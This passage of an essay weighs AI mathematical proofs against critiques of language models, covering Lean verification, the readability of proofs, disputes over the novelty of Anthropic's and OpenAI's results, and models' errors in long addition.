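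The point about reinforcement learning is stronger. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they had trained an earlier mathematics model by rewarding good behaviour, and that letting it think for hours brought surprising gains. The proofs come from models with this further training, so they don't show what a network trained only to predict text could do, which is what Bender and Koller argued about.

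Reinforcement learning changes the network's own parameters, so critics can't use this point to exempt language models altogether. Mitchell's distinction between language models and whole AI systems might apply if outside software had done the work. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the system behind the May result as a large language model trained for general reasoning. The researchers gave it the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right.

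### Proofs that nobody understands

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, of which Lean had checked 162. They think people are celebrating the wrong thing, and argue that a proof nobody can follow "fails to function as a proof at all".

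There is a real risk that a model translating a conjecture into Lean will get a definition wrong and correctly prove the wrong statement. Mathematicians have made similar mistakes. Leonhard Euler's formula, that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame because Euler had assumed that solids have no holes. Mathematicians took another century to state the condition properly. People can check a definition without reading the whole proof, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that this human judgement matters more as machines take over the rest of the work.

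DeMillo and Lipton also distrust the checker. They report that people found several bugs in Lean in the summer of 2026, and that it had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Aaronson agrees that such bugs need urgent repair. But he observed in November that authors had so far retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate and none that had one.

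Their main objection would apply even if the definitions and software were flawless. They argue that a proof is valuable because other people can use its ideas elsewhere, so an unreadable one has a value of "effectively zero". That seems exaggerated, because human mathematicians substantially improved on the May result within weeks, and Morrison has started a public project to translate the lasagna proof into Lean. The complaint about attention is harder to dismiss, because few people are qualified to read such papers and OpenAI released hundreds in one day.

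None of this supports the recombination claim, because whether anyone understands a proof is a separate question from how a model found it. DeMillo and Lipton's view is closer to the claim about meaning. They call a proof a message, and for Bender and Koller a message has meaning only through someone's communicative intent. A model could prove every open conjecture without having such intent. Checking the proofs in Lean wouldn't show intent either, since Lean checks only their form.

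### Whether a result is new

Showing that a result is right is often easier than showing that it is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an unknown enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

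Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Two groups that search the same kind of data may well find the same thing independently. An outsider can't tell whether that happened here, because a search of published text would find no earlier report in either case. Searching the training text wouldn't settle the question, since an idea can also reach a model through a prompt or through the people who direct its search.

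In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard rumours of unpublished work by him and a colleague and had then concentrated on a neglected version of the problem, but OpenAI denied all the allegations. A rumour can save a great deal of searching by indicating which approach will work, even though it doesn't contain a proof.

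Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result after hearing that OpenAI might have a proof.

### Research mathematics and long addition

Long sums of random digits avoid this difficulty, because nobody can have given the model a hint. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, still got some sums of 300 or more digits wrong. The contrast is especially odd because one of the October papers gives a new method for multiplying very long numbers. Its running time for *n*-digit numbers grows slightly more slowly than n × log n, but the saving is far too small to matter in practice.

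Mistakes matter less when searching for a proof than when adding long numbers. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten and can recognise it, it has a 96% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts. A model that gets one long sum in ten right, and can't tell which one, is useless for addition.

A collection of proofs also differs from a score on an addition test because it leaves out failures, which the test counts. OpenAI published figures on how many problems its mathematics model attempted, but OpenAI chose those problems. That model is different from GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI had not released it when the October papers appeared, so outsiders could not test it on long sums.

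Mistakes in long sums were poor evidence that language models could not do research mathematics. People who can prove a research theorem learned to add long before, but computers have never followed that order. A pocket calculator, for example, can add but can't prove theorems. For the same reason, the proofs don't show that a model will add a long column of figures correctly, and anyone who needs the total should have it use a calculator.
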